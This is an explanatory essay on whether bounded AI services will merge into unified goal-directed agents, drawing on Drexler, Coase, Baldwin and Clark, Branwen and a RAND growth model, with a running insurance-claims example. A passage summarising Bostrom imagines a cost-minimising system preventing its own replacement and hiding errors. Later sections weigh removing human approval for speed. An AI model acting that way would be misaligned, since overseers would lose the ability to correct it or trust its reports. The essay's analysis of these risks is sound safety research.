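# Why modular AI services might integrate into unified goal-directed systems

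## AI services, agents and the boundary of the firm

AI services are integrated when separate AI systems, each built for a bounded task, come under a single owner, controller, course of training or goal. This matters to AI safety because some researchers expect advanced AI to consist of many such services, and expect this form to avoid the dangers of one powerful system pursuing its own long-term goal. That expectation depends on companies having reason to keep the services separate. Companies face a similar choice between doing work themselves and buying it from outsiders, which economists have studied since the 1930s. Their theory of the firm offers a way to study what might bring AI services together or keep them separate, though it applies to AI systems less directly than the resemblance suggests.

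### Services, tools and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition follows *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler's example is machine translation. The system receives a text and returns a translation, and the task is then complete, however much chemistry or history the system needed to know to translate the text well.

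A company might handle motor insurance claims with four services. The first reads the claim form, the photographs and the garage's estimate, and produces a record with fixed fields. The second, a fraud detector, takes that record and returns a number for the likelihood of fraud. The third works out what the company should pay, if anything, and the fourth writes to tell the customer. Each service is a module, a part that the company can change without changing the rest, and each deals with the others through an interface, an agreed channel and format. If a better fraud detector comes on the market, the company can switch to it, provided it accepts the same record and returns the same sort of number.

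Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, a similar system that the German insurer has used since July 2025 to handle Australian claims for food that spoiled in power cuts. Its seven components are a planner, a security monitor, separate checks on coverage, weather and fraud, a payout calculator, and an auditor that writes up the others' decisions. They finish in less than five minutes, and an employee then decides on the payment.

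A tool acts when a person or another system calls on it, and leaves the next step to the caller. The fraud detector is a tool as long as a claims handler reads its score and decides what to do. Whether a system is a tool depends on how it is used as much as on the software. Nemo stops before payment, whereas Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025 went through fully automatically.

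An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach an outcome. Suppose the motor insurer adds a system that chases missing paperwork. It emails the garage, waits two days, telephones, tries the customer instead, and stops when the file is complete or three weeks have passed. This agent is also a service, because its result, effort and time are all limited. Drexler likewise treats agents as one class of products that provide services. Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. Nemo's "weather agent" checks whether a weather event matches the claim, which makes it a service but hardly an agent.

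A system is goal-directed to the degree that it acts to bring about an outcome across varied circumstances and changes its plans when something obstructs them. A paperwork chaser that sends the same email every Monday is barely goal-directed, while one that finds another way to get the estimate after the garage has gone out of business is considerably more so. Some definitions combine agency with goal-directedness. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026), for example, describes an AI agent as a single autonomous system pursuing goals in an environment. Separating the two is useful because a system can take a long series of actions with little ability to work around an obstacle.

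Fears about goal-directed systems mostly concern goals with no natural end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a capable system has a final goal that reaches indefinitely into the future, almost any such goal will be served by staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable. People who want to correct the system or switch it off are then obstacles. Drexler accepts much of this argument. If the insurer's system had the goal of keeping the total cost of claims as low as possible for as long as possible, its best plans might well include preventing its own replacement and hiding errors that would lead people to replace it. A service that assesses one claim and then finishes gains nothing from such steps, and Drexler argues that pursuing them would make it worse at its job. On this view, the level of intelligence does not matter much,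 since a developer can apply a very capable system to a small task. But Drexler adds that the organisations and agents that employ services may seek power with them.

### Coase's question and the make-or-buy decision

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why so much production takes place inside firms, under managers' orders, if prices can coordinate it without anyone in charge. Economists of the time described how, when a kind of labour earns more in one use than another, labour moves there until the difference disappears. Coase pointed out that within a company, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it.

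Coase's answer was that using the market has a cost. Buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), added the costs of inspecting what arrives and settling disputes. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding, specifying, bargaining over, checking and enforcing an exchange with an outside party. For the motor insurer, buying fraud detection means comparing vendors, agreeing a price per claim, specifying a tolerable rate of false accusations, testing whether the vendor keeps to it, and arguing about who is to blame when an honest customer is refused.

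An employment contract avoids much of this. The employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the contract states only the limits. Coase thought this most useful where a buyer wants a long-term relationship but cannot foresee its own needs, which happens more often with services than with goods. After a hailstorm, for example, an insurer with its own fraud team can tell it that afternoon to check claims for dented bonnets more closely, while an insurer that buys fraud detection may have to renegotiate its contract.

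Coase also asked why one big firm does not carry out all production, and his main answer was that management yields diminishing returns. As a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one costs more to organise, and managers more often misallocate resources. He expected both problems to grow faster when the transactions differ in kind, take place far apart or face frequent price changes. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organising it in another firm.

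For a single piece of work this becomes the make-or-buy decision. Let *c* be the cost of producing the work in-house and *d* the internal coordination cost, meaning the cost of directing, informing and checking it inside the organisation. Let *p* be an outside supplier's price and *t* the transaction cost of dealing with that supplier. The company does better to make than to buy when

*c* + *d* < *p* + *t*.

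When production costs are equal (*c* = *p*), this reduces to *d* < *t*, meaning that the firm does the work itself when directing it costs less than contracting for it. Suppose a vendor charges the insurer 40 cents to screen a claim and dealing with the vendor adds 15, while the insurer could screen the claim itself for 42 cents and manage the work for 8. Screening in-house costs 50 cents and buying costs 55, so the insurer builds its own detector. If the insurer later takes on twenty more systems and its managers are overstretched, the cost of managing the work might rise to 16 cents a claim. Screening in-house would then cost 58 cents, making the vendor cheaper even though the cost of the screening itself hasn't changed.

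The rule can hold even if managers don't do this calculation. Coase argued in 1991 that competition enforces the rule, because a firm survives only if it coordinates work at a lower cost than the market or another firm would.

Insurers' use of AI fits the rule loosely. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI and found that they rely heavily on outside providers. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that insurers tend to buy ready-made products for general needs and build their own applications for core processes where they want an edge over competitors. Klotz notes that wanting an edge, which is a separate motive from saving on transaction costs, can justify in-house work even where buying would be cheaper, so the pattern is weak evidence for Coase's mechanism. A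 single insurer can also do both. McKinsey's *Rewiring the insurance claims journey with AI* reports that Aviva's analytics team built more than 80 AI models for its claims process, and Aviva (2022) also signed an agreement with the British company Tractable for software that estimates repair costs from photographs.

*Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on companies that sell AI products to particular industries, lists three options for the customer: build the capability, buy an integrated product, or assemble components from separate providers and do the work of making them fit together. DLA Piper reports that when insurers say they build their own AI, they mostly write applications on top of existing models, either a supplier's or open-source ones. Among respondents, 38% feed their own documents to a model without changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, while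 21% retrain a model on internal data. A single service can therefore lie partly inside the firm and partly outside it. Klotz describes such arrangements as a hybrid of firm and market, in which a company owns its code and depends on outside AI to run or maintain it.

### Four things that integration can mean

Coase defined "integration" as one firm taking over transactions that separate firms previously made with each other on a market. For AI services, the word can refer to at least four different changes.

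- **Common ownership:** one firm owns the services.
- **Central direction:** one orchestrator decides what the services do. An orchestrator is the component that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other components and combines the results.
- **Joint training:** the parts share weights, or developers optimise them together on the result of the whole.
- **Single objective:** the whole system selects its actions to advance one goal.

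The motor insurer could have any one of these without the other three. If it owns all four services, but a different team trained each one and claims handlers open whichever they need, the services have only common ownership. One firm could own a hundred models this way. Aviva has 80 or more, which shows that a single company can accumulate many models, but the count doesn't show how far Aviva connected them.

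The insurer could rent each service from a different vendor and write a small program that passes claims along by fixed rules, sending any above a certain fraud score to a person. The program would direct services that belong to four other companies and have no training in common. It would apply its rules without checking whether they serve a goal. In a real case, the data company Verisk has made its insurance analytics available inside Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a standardised connector, so one firm's model can direct another firm's services.

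AI services can be jointly trained without having a common owner, a common task or an orchestrator that connects them. For example, four vendors could take the same open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download, give it different instructions, and sell a document reader, a fraud detector, a payment calculator and a letter writer. All four services would run on identical weights.

Closed models come close to this. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was adopting Claude for software development, for an internal platform open to all its employees, and for agents that process motor and health claims. The same month Travelers (2026), an American insurer, announced it was giving Claude assistants to nearly 10,000 engineers, analysts and other staff. Anthropic owns the model in both cases, so that layer has a common owner, but each insurer decides how to use the model. A hundred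 insurers could use the same model while competing with one another for customers.

A single objective can also arise alone, though the case is more contrived. Imagine that the insurer pays its four vendors a share of any fall in its yearly claims bill, and that each vendor rebuilds its service to select whatever actions lower the bill. The document reader starts to demand extra paperwork because some claimants will then give up. The letter writer words refusals to discourage appeals. Four companies own these services, trained them separately and run them without an orchestrator, yet together the services pursue one goal. The payment scheme gave the vendors a common interest, but the services took on the objective only because the vendors built it into them.

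The theory of the firm applies directly to the first of the four, common ownership. It does not settle whether services are centrally directed. Coase defined a firm as the relationships that arise when the direction of resources depends on an entrepreneur, but he meant a manager's authority over what the firm has hired, and a manager may use that authority to leave those resources unconnected. Coase observed that a department store can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it. Make-or-buy reasoning can explain why a fraud detector belongs to the insurer and not to a vendor, but not why the detector should take instructions from an orchestrator, still less why it should share weights with the letter writer. Even responsibility can be separate from ownership. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when AI systems do the work, the boundary around who performs a task can diverge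 from the boundary around who must answer for it.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), compares the worry that AI services will fuse into large "lumps" with the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He notes that firms tend to make for themselves whatever needs tight coordination with their central decisions or is hard to contract for, and that smaller units otherwise tend to be more efficient. The comparison is useful but limited, because a lump is one system that performs many tasks, while a giant firm may own thousands of systems that each perform one.

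Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies Coase's question to the inside of an AI system by asking why every parameter isn't a separate module competing for resources. Following Coase, Chai answers that competition between modules uses up computation, so a module's boundary should fall where coordinating within it uses as many resources as competing across it. But an AI system has no internal counterpart to the market pressure that ruins firms with badly drawn boundaries. Developers might supply that pressure by comparing joined and separate designs and keeping whichever works better for the money, in which case the argument depends on evidence about how the designs perform.

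The four kinds of integration may still encourage one another. A company that owns all four claims services holds all their data and can retrain them together, which separate vendors could do only by agreement. Training them together to reduce the yearly claims bill might produce a system that pursues a lower bill in ways nobody asked for. Coase's theory can help explain only the step from shared ownership to joint training, which depends on what companies find profitable. Whether joint training produces such a system depends on what training does to a model.

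## The case that AI services stay separate

Drexler makes the fullest argument that AI will remain a collection of services. He bases it on how companies develop AI as well as on what the finished systems do. Older work in two fields supports his argument. Economists have found limits to the growth of firms, and design researchers have worked out what a company gains when it can replace one part of a product at a time.

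### General capability without a general agent

Drexler starts with AI research and development, where progress comes from many technical jobs, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs are loosely connected, and none of them needs a worker who can do everything. If AI will eventually be able to do any human job, it will be able to do these too, and developers will hand them over piece by piece. By 2019, developers were already using programs to search for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

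The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured a single system that rewrites itself. In Drexler's version, the same feedback runs through AI research as a whole. A better tool for designing chips helps whoever trains the next translation system, and no system has to modify itself. Drexler thinks this is also the shorter path, because requiring the system that develops AI to be autonomous and tightly integrated would make a hard task harder.

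Drexler also argues that AI products need not keep learning while they work, as human experts do. A developer can train a system, freeze it and release it, then use the experience of many copies to train and test the next version. For example, self-driving cars can together supply a central training process with millions of miles of driving a day. Similarly, the vendor of a fraud detector could collect disputed claims from fifty insurers and send all of them a better detector. A detector that retrained itself inside one insurance company would learn only from that company's claims, and it would be harder to test because it would keep changing after the test.

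AI services can also develop new AI services. Suppose the motor insurer wants to assess hail damage from drone photographs, and nobody sells such a product. One service could clarify the request with the insurer's staff. Others could propose designs, assemble training data, build the system, look for its failures and monitor it in use. Each would do a bounded job. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the group of services has that ability even though no single service does. Drexler calls the full arrangement "comprehensive AI services".

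Drexler considers two reasons why general agents might be unavoidable. They might arise because self-improving AI turns into one, or because an agent would be so valuable that people could not resist building it. The first reason fails if AI can improve without a self-improving agent, and the second fails if services can already supply whatever the agent would. Technology that could build a self-improving agent could first speed up ordinary AI development, and developers who had it would gain little by sealing it inside a system they could not inspect. Drexler still expects some people to build general agents out of scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition, and accepts that advanced services would make this easier.

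The argument gives good reason to think that a general agent is unnecessary, but less reason to think that customers wouldn't prefer one. A company that could get a job done with forty services might pay more for a single system if coordinating the forty is slow or prone to error. The fact that both arrangements are possible doesn't show how difficult that coordination would be.

Drexler's argument also allows for several kinds of integration. Automated development is compatible with strong centralisation, so one firm might own all the services. Some services coordinate others, so central direction is part of the design. Drexler expects complex services to be neither atomised nor monolithic, which doesn't settle how large a single service will grow. The argument is aimed at a single system that develops its own abilities, acts in the world and pursues lasting goals.

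### Hidden interiors and visible interfaces

Drexler expects services to stay distinct partly because software engineers already build complex systems from distinct parts. They divide a program so that each part deals with one matter (separation of concerns), and they hide each part's inner workings so that other parts can interact with it only through its interface (encapsulation).

Suppose the insurer's fraud detector counts claims from each address to calculate its score, and a programmer has the letter writer read this count directly. When the insurer later buys a new detector that doesn't keep the count, the letters go wrong for a reason the letters team wouldn't think to look for. Encapsulation prevents this by blocking the letter writer from reading the detector's internal data. However, the letter writer then has to do without useful information until the two teams agree to add it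 to the interface.

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three purposes for dividing a design this way: keeping complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and allowing for an uncertain future. At the insurer, the letters team doesn't need to understand fraud, four teams can work at once, and the company doesn't have to decide now which fraud detector it will want in three years.

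For AI, clear boundaries between components also make them easier to check and control. Nobody can read a neural network's weights as a programmer reads code, but a company can record everything that goes into a component and everything that comes out. Drexler points out that a system can be transparent as a whole even when its components are opaque. The insurer can try a fraud detector on a thousand old claims whose outcomes it knows, withhold information that the detector doesn't need, and have a second system criticise the scores. Critics reply that end-to-end training produces better systems than any division that people design. If they are right, developers who keep components separate for these reasons would get worse results.

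### How language models changed the argument

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler imagined specialised systems for specialised services. By 2023, when he looked back on the report, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, but he argued that the services view had held up well. Companies adapt a general model to a particular job with further training or written instructions, so general ability makes focused services easier to supply.

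Part of Drexler's 2019 case was that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He later accepted that language models had weakened this point significantly, though not decisively, by showing how much one system could do. General agents looked more accessible than he had thought, and he considered their development likely, though he still saw little value in them. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions, coordinate other models, and function as general agents do, while being built differently.

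In the 2019 version, a translator and a claims assistant could be different programs with different knowledge. By 2023 they could be the same weights with different instructions, which is one form of joint training. Their assignments stay separate, because each has a bounded task, limited information and a point at which it stops. Arranging this costs a company far less than training forty systems. Undoing it also costs less, since widening the task may take only new instructions and permissions.

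Drexler restated the position in January 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws together two years of his writing. He writes that systems of several components are dominant and that orchestration is central to AI development. In his view, much of what companies call "agentic" is a workflow that organises bounded tasks. He models more ambitious work on human institutions, which have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no one person understood the whole project. Competing AI systems would draft plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out the pieces within fixed budgets, and other systems would watch for problems.

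The evidence offered for the claim of dominance is thin. A footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* quotes a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which says that compound systems "increasingly" obtain the best results. That is a weaker claim, and the post was almost two years old when Drexler cited it. A compound system can also be highly unified. If a model plans for weeks and calls a search engine, a calculator and a database, the system has several components, but the model makes all the important decisions. The number of components therefore reveals little about whether the planning model has a bounded job. In the same essay, Drexler allows that developers may build unified agents, but argues that high capability doesn't require them.

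### What the size of firms suggests

Hanson's support for Drexler rests on the make-or-buy reasoning described earlier. *How Lumpy AI Services?* says that thinkers such as Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists then to merge. Hanson writes that most scholars now reject the idea that firms would become huge without regulation, and he thinks people who worry about AI are repeating the mistake. He compares them to beginning programmers, who overestimate how easily they can build a large system without much internal structure. The best learning systems of 2019 had a good deal of structure, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need more.

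Hanson had long argued that no single AI project was likely to race ahead of the rest of the world, because single innovations are rarely large enough to create such a lead. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he reads Drexler as making a similar argument about how many tasks one system has to perform together to perform them efficiently. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics accept that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides, but disagree with Drexler about efficiency. If splitting up a wide range of tasks would be very wasteful, one system will perform them all, and the values that drive it will matter a great deal.

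Large technology companies look like evidence against Hanson. He replies that several policies and practices make such companies larger than they would otherwise be:

- incentives to form patent pools, in which companies combine their patents and license them together;
- the fixed costs of complying with regulation;
- taxes and regulations that apply to exchanges between firms but not to the same exchanges within a firm;
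- the lack of common-carrier rules in new network industries, which would oblige a network's owner to serve all comers on similar terms.

Fixed costs favour large firms, which can spread them over more sales. If compliance costs a fraud-detection vendor $1 million a year, that is 10 cents a claim if it screens ten million claims and $10 a claim if it screens a hundred thousand. Taxes on exchanges between firms affect the make-or-buy rule by raising the cost of buying. In the earlier example, once managers were overstretched, screening a claim cost the insurer 58 cents in-house and 55 cents through a vendor, including the vendor's price of 40 cents. A 10% tax on that price would add 4 cents and raise the cost of buying to 59 cents. The insurer would then build its own detector, even though neither the technology nor anyone's skill had changed.

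Hanson recommends removing such pressures if large suppliers of AI services are dangerous. If tax and regulation explain some of a technology company's size, its size is weak evidence that merged services work better. It is also weak evidence that they work worse, because a company that grew for tax reasons can still train its services together later. The failed forecasts about monopolies are also weak evidence that services will stay separate, since even a small company could run all its work through one AI system. Hanson's case is strongest against the assumption that things merge unless someone stops them. Firms mostly haven't merged, and they have other reasons to keep some services apart, including liability and confidentiality.

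### The option value of modularity

The computer industry is an example of separation replacing integration. In 1980, the dominant companies, such as IBM, DEC and Wang, made most of what went into their own machines. By 2000, companies of this kind had essentially disappeared, according to *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017). Firms specialised in chips, computers, operating systems or applications, and customers or specialist integrators put the pieces together. Baldwin attributes the change largely to modular design and its value when nobody knows which improvements will succeed.

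Baldwin illustrates the point with a computer made of four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Engineers redesign all four, and each new design is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If the components depend on one another, the company must take all four new designs or none. Of the sixteen equally likely outcomes, one gains $80 and four gain $40. In the other eleven, the company gains nothing by switching and may as well keep the old machine. The average gain is (80 + 4 × 40)/16, or $15. If the company can judge each component separately, it keeps the successes and discards the failures. Each component then adds $10 on average, for a total of $40.

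The same reasoning works when gains can take any size. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed it in *Design Rules* (2000), using the theory of financial options. An option is a right to do something without an obligation to do it, and a redesign resembles one because the company can always keep the old version. Suppose the gain from redesigning a whole system follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 100. Half the time the redesign makes things worse and the company discards it. The other half of the time it helps, by about 80 on average. The redesign is therefore worth about 40 before anyone knows how it will turn out:

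E[max(*X*, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ = 40.

Now divide the same system into four independent modules and divide the variance equally among them. The variance of the whole is 100², or 10,000, so each module has a variance of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50. The option to replace one module is worth 0.4 × 50, or 20, and the four options are worth 80. With *n* equal modules the total is

*n* × 0.4 × σ/√*n* = 0.4σ√*n*.

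The extra 40 comes entirely from choosing module by module, since the uncertainty about the redesign as a whole and the engineers' skill are the same in both cases. With an undivided redesign, the company has to keep or discard the good and bad parts together.

Rival suppliers make the option more valuable. If two of them independently attempt a module and the insurer can take the better attempt or keep what it has, the option is worth about 0.68 standard deviations instead of 0.4. For four modules that comes to about 136, compared with 68 for two attempts at the undivided system, before counting the cost of the extra attempts. The option is also worth more when results vary more, because the company can reject the failures. Nobody can reliably predict which new AI model will do a job best, so by this reasoning the freedom to swap services should be worth a lot.

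A production line, by contrast, is what Baldwin calls a step process, in which every step is essential and the slowest one sets the pace. Extra variation in any step tends to lower output, and a single firm with authority over the whole line can find the bottleneck and relieve it. Baldwin uses this to explain the rise of large integrated manufacturers in the late nineteenth century. The insurer's claims process is partly a step process. The insurer can replace each service separately, but a letter can't go out until another service has worked out the payment. Running more copies of a program will clear most queues, but payments will still be delayed if an employee has to approve every one.

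### The cost of interfaces and dependence between parts

The figure of 80 leaves out the cost of dividing the system. Someone has to decide what each module does, set the format in which the modules exchange information, and check that they work together. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtract this cost from the combined value of the modules' options and recommend a new modular design only if the result is positive. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, note that the cost usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules.

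Suppose the cost of interfaces rises by 5 for each module, while an undivided system needs no interfaces. That cost eventually exceeds the option value of dividing the system, which grows only with the square root of the number of modules.

| Modules | Option value | Cost of interfaces | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 16 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 64 | 319 | 320 | −1 |

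Here the company does best with about sixteen modules. If each module's interfaces cost 10, leaving the system whole is at least as good as any division. The argument therefore supports some separation when interfaces are cheap, but it gives no reason to divide a system as finely as possible. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* reports a simulation with a similar result. Too much integration slowed adaptation and could lock a system into an inferior design. Extremely fine division was worse, because the system kept cycling without improving.

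Dependence between parts also means that replacing one module may force changes elsewhere. Clark and Baldwin's model allows for some of this by distinguishing hidden modules, which designers can change freely, from visible ones, which set rules that others must follow. But *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, by Cai and Sullivan, found that the model omits indirect ripple effects, in which one change requires a second and the second requires a third. For example, a new document reader might describe damage in different words, which could distort the fraud scores and, through them, the payments. If each replacement in the four-module example sets off repairs that cost 25, the company will replace a module only when the gain exceeds 25. Before the cost of any interfaces, the four options together are then worth about 40, the same as the undivided redesign.

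The other problem is that Baldwin and Clark assume modules succeed or fail independently. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, call this assumption convenient but unrealistic. They show that when the modules' outcomes are perfectly correlated with one another and with the whole system's, and carry the same risk, splitting the system adds no value unless the modules are also cheaper or more valuable in themselves. In the four-module example, with the overall variance held at 10,000, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of modules reduces the value from 80 to about 50, and a perfect correlation reduces it to 40.

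Services built on the same language model are likely to be correlated in this way. If the insurer's document reader, fraud detector and letter writer all run on one company's model, a new version may improve or worsen all three, so choosing among them separately is worth less. The insurer can recover some of the value by using models from different developers, but it has to keep several sets of interfaces working as each developer changes its model. None of these quantities is easy to measure. A fraud detector that nobody has built yet, unlike a share, has no price history from which to estimate its volatility.

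## The case that unified agents outcompete services

Drexler's critics mostly accept that AI services could do much of the world's work, but they doubt that services would do it as quickly, cheaply or well as a unified agent. A unified agent is a single system that performs a wide range of tasks and chooses its own actions across all of them. Unlike a typical service of 2019, it acts without waiting for a person's approval, decides how to go about a task, and covers many tasks. An argument for one of these features may not support the others. For example, a fraud detector could block payments without asking anyone and still handle only fraud.

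### The delay caused by human approval

The AI writer Gwern Branwen makes the argument about speed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Holden Karnofsky. In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. He thought that developers could set most software to show its answer instead of acting on it, and that this would make AI much safer while keeping it extremely useful. Branwen replies that people want to be at their destination more than they want good directions.

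The cost of keeping a person involved follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with several steps. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time that a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the trading program accounts for half the delay, *h* is 0.5. Making the program ten times faster then makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the program alone can make the process more than twice as fast.

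As software gets faster, a company gains a larger speedup by removing the person who checks its work. Suppose a motor insurer's software spends five minutes on a claim and an employee then spends five minutes approving the payment. Removing the employee cuts the time from ten minutes to five, which is twice as fast. If better software needs only half a minute, removing the employee cuts the time from five and a half minutes to half a minute, which is eleven times as fast. Branwen concludes that a company might eventually replace the person even with an AI that is worse in many respects other than speed.

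This incentive is stronger when delays cost more. The insurer can hire more employees if claims pile up, and few customers would change insurers over a five-minute delay. A trading firm can't fix its delays by hiring, because prices move while people think. Branwen suggests that this is why people struggled to step in before losses mounted at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went wrong.

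People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people still helped considerably by choosing among the suggested moves. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for removing people because its rules are fixed and the winner is always clear. An insurer, by contrast, may want an employee to approve payments because someone has to answer for them, and Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields.

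Peter McCluskey finds much of Drexler's report persuasive but shares the worry about speed. In his review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he considers a system told to cure cancer. Left to itself, it might choose a solution that people would reject, such as putting patients into cryonic suspension. Drexler would have people split the project into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each goal is acceptable. McCluskey guesses that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months, and expects most people to accept that in exchange for lower risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would give someone a strong reason to use an agent instead, but found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". High-frequency trading may be such a case, although a trading program can act without approval and still have a narrow task and a fixed budget.

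A commenter on Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* is about 85% confident that Drexler is close enough to right about modularity, but only about 55% confident that human oversight can be fast enough to compete with agents. Both figures are personal judgements with no calculation behind them. The commenter is almost certainly McCluskey, since he refers to his own post about Drexler's ideas and responds to Hanson's criticism of McCluskey's review. He calls the speed of oversight his biggest doubt, but he is also unsure what to compare it with, because an agent that often stops to ask for approval would be slow too.

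### What the economy might gain from agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy would lose by keeping people in charge of the work. It compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI systems can also replace workers and researchers, and companies can create more of these systems by buying more computers.

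Let *Y* be output, *K* physical capital, *A* the level of technology and *H* the number of human workers. Output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65.

Agent World adds *N* AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *ωN*))^0.65.

If the agents did as much work as the human workforce, output would rise by about 57% with the same capital and technology, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57. The human workforce grows by less than 1% a year in both worlds, while the number of agents can grow as fast as companies buy hardware, or faster once agents can replicate themselves. Agents also add to the number of researchers, which speeds up the growth of *A*.

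Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, allowing one agent to do the work of between one and ten people. The economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, output with agents was on average about 3.6 times output with tools, but a minority of extreme runs pulls that average up. The median growth rates were 4.6% and 2.0%, which over twenty years would make the economy with agents only about 1.65 times as large as the one with tools.

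Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, when agents were few and not very productive. The equations for research help explain how. With tools that raise their output by half, 100 human researchers would do the work of 150. The equation for Agent World leaves out this boost and adds the agents' work instead, so if each agent is worth two people, it takes 25 agents to match Tool World. A thousand agents would bring the total to 2,100.

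The large advantage for agents follows mostly from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. Human population growth limits Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes that limit. The model also assumes that agents can perfectly replace people and that developers have already made them safe. Even so, a very cautious planner would choose Tool World if its extra safety were worth about 1.2 times the economy's output in 2025, while one with little aversion to risk would need about 2.8 times.

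The model measures the incentive to let AI work without people, not the incentive to combine services. Its agents are separate workers, numbering in the billions in some runs, and the equations don't require any of them to do more than one job. An economy of bounded services that act without approval would resemble Agent World more than Tool World. The model also omits the cost of coordinating the agents, which matters a great deal to the choice between many services and one system. Sytsma lists this omission as a reason the growth figures may be too high.

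### Choosing data, computation and tools

Branwen also argues that freedom to act makes a system more capable, even at tasks that only require an answer. One reason is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an insurer sends an inspector whenever a repair costs more than some threshold between $0 and $10,000, and a program has to find that threshold to within $10. It would need on the order of a thousand randomly chosen claims, but only ten questions if it could choose which amounts to ask about, because it could start with $5,000 and halve the remaining range each time. Few real problems are this simple, but the example shows how large the advantage can be.

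In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen finds choices to be made at every level of a neural network. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to work on a hard case, and when to consult a memory or database. Other programs can choose its training examples and settings, or design the network itself. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became better than any human only after it played against itself and explored positions that never came up in the human games.

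Branwen gives a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can do better whenever acting would help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation to train, but expects them to outperform tools as computers improve and tasks become harder.

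This is a strong argument against building AI that makes no choices of its own, but a weaker one against Drexler's services. Translation systems choose which words of a sentence to concentrate on, which Branwen counts as a kind of action, but they still return one translation and stop. When YouTube's engineers replaced a recommendation system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations, the work's lead author called it the site's largest single improvement in two years. The new system is more like an agent, which potentially makes it more worrying, but its job is still to recommend videos.

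Branwen and Drexler both cite programs that design neural networks as evidence. Branwen treats them as part of what makes a system an agent, while Drexler treats them as separate services that help people develop AI. Branwen does describe one arrangement that would favour large units. A company such as Google could let customers upload their data and state what each kind of error costs them. One network would then design a system for every customer and learn from thousands of earlier jobs. The company with the most customers would probably design the best systems, although each customer might still receive a separate, bounded service.

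### Work that does not divide cleanly

In January 2019, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler several times, argued more directly for unity in *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services). Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system with superhuman general ability. But he expected that system to be an agent with open-ended goals, because humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals who pursue such goals.

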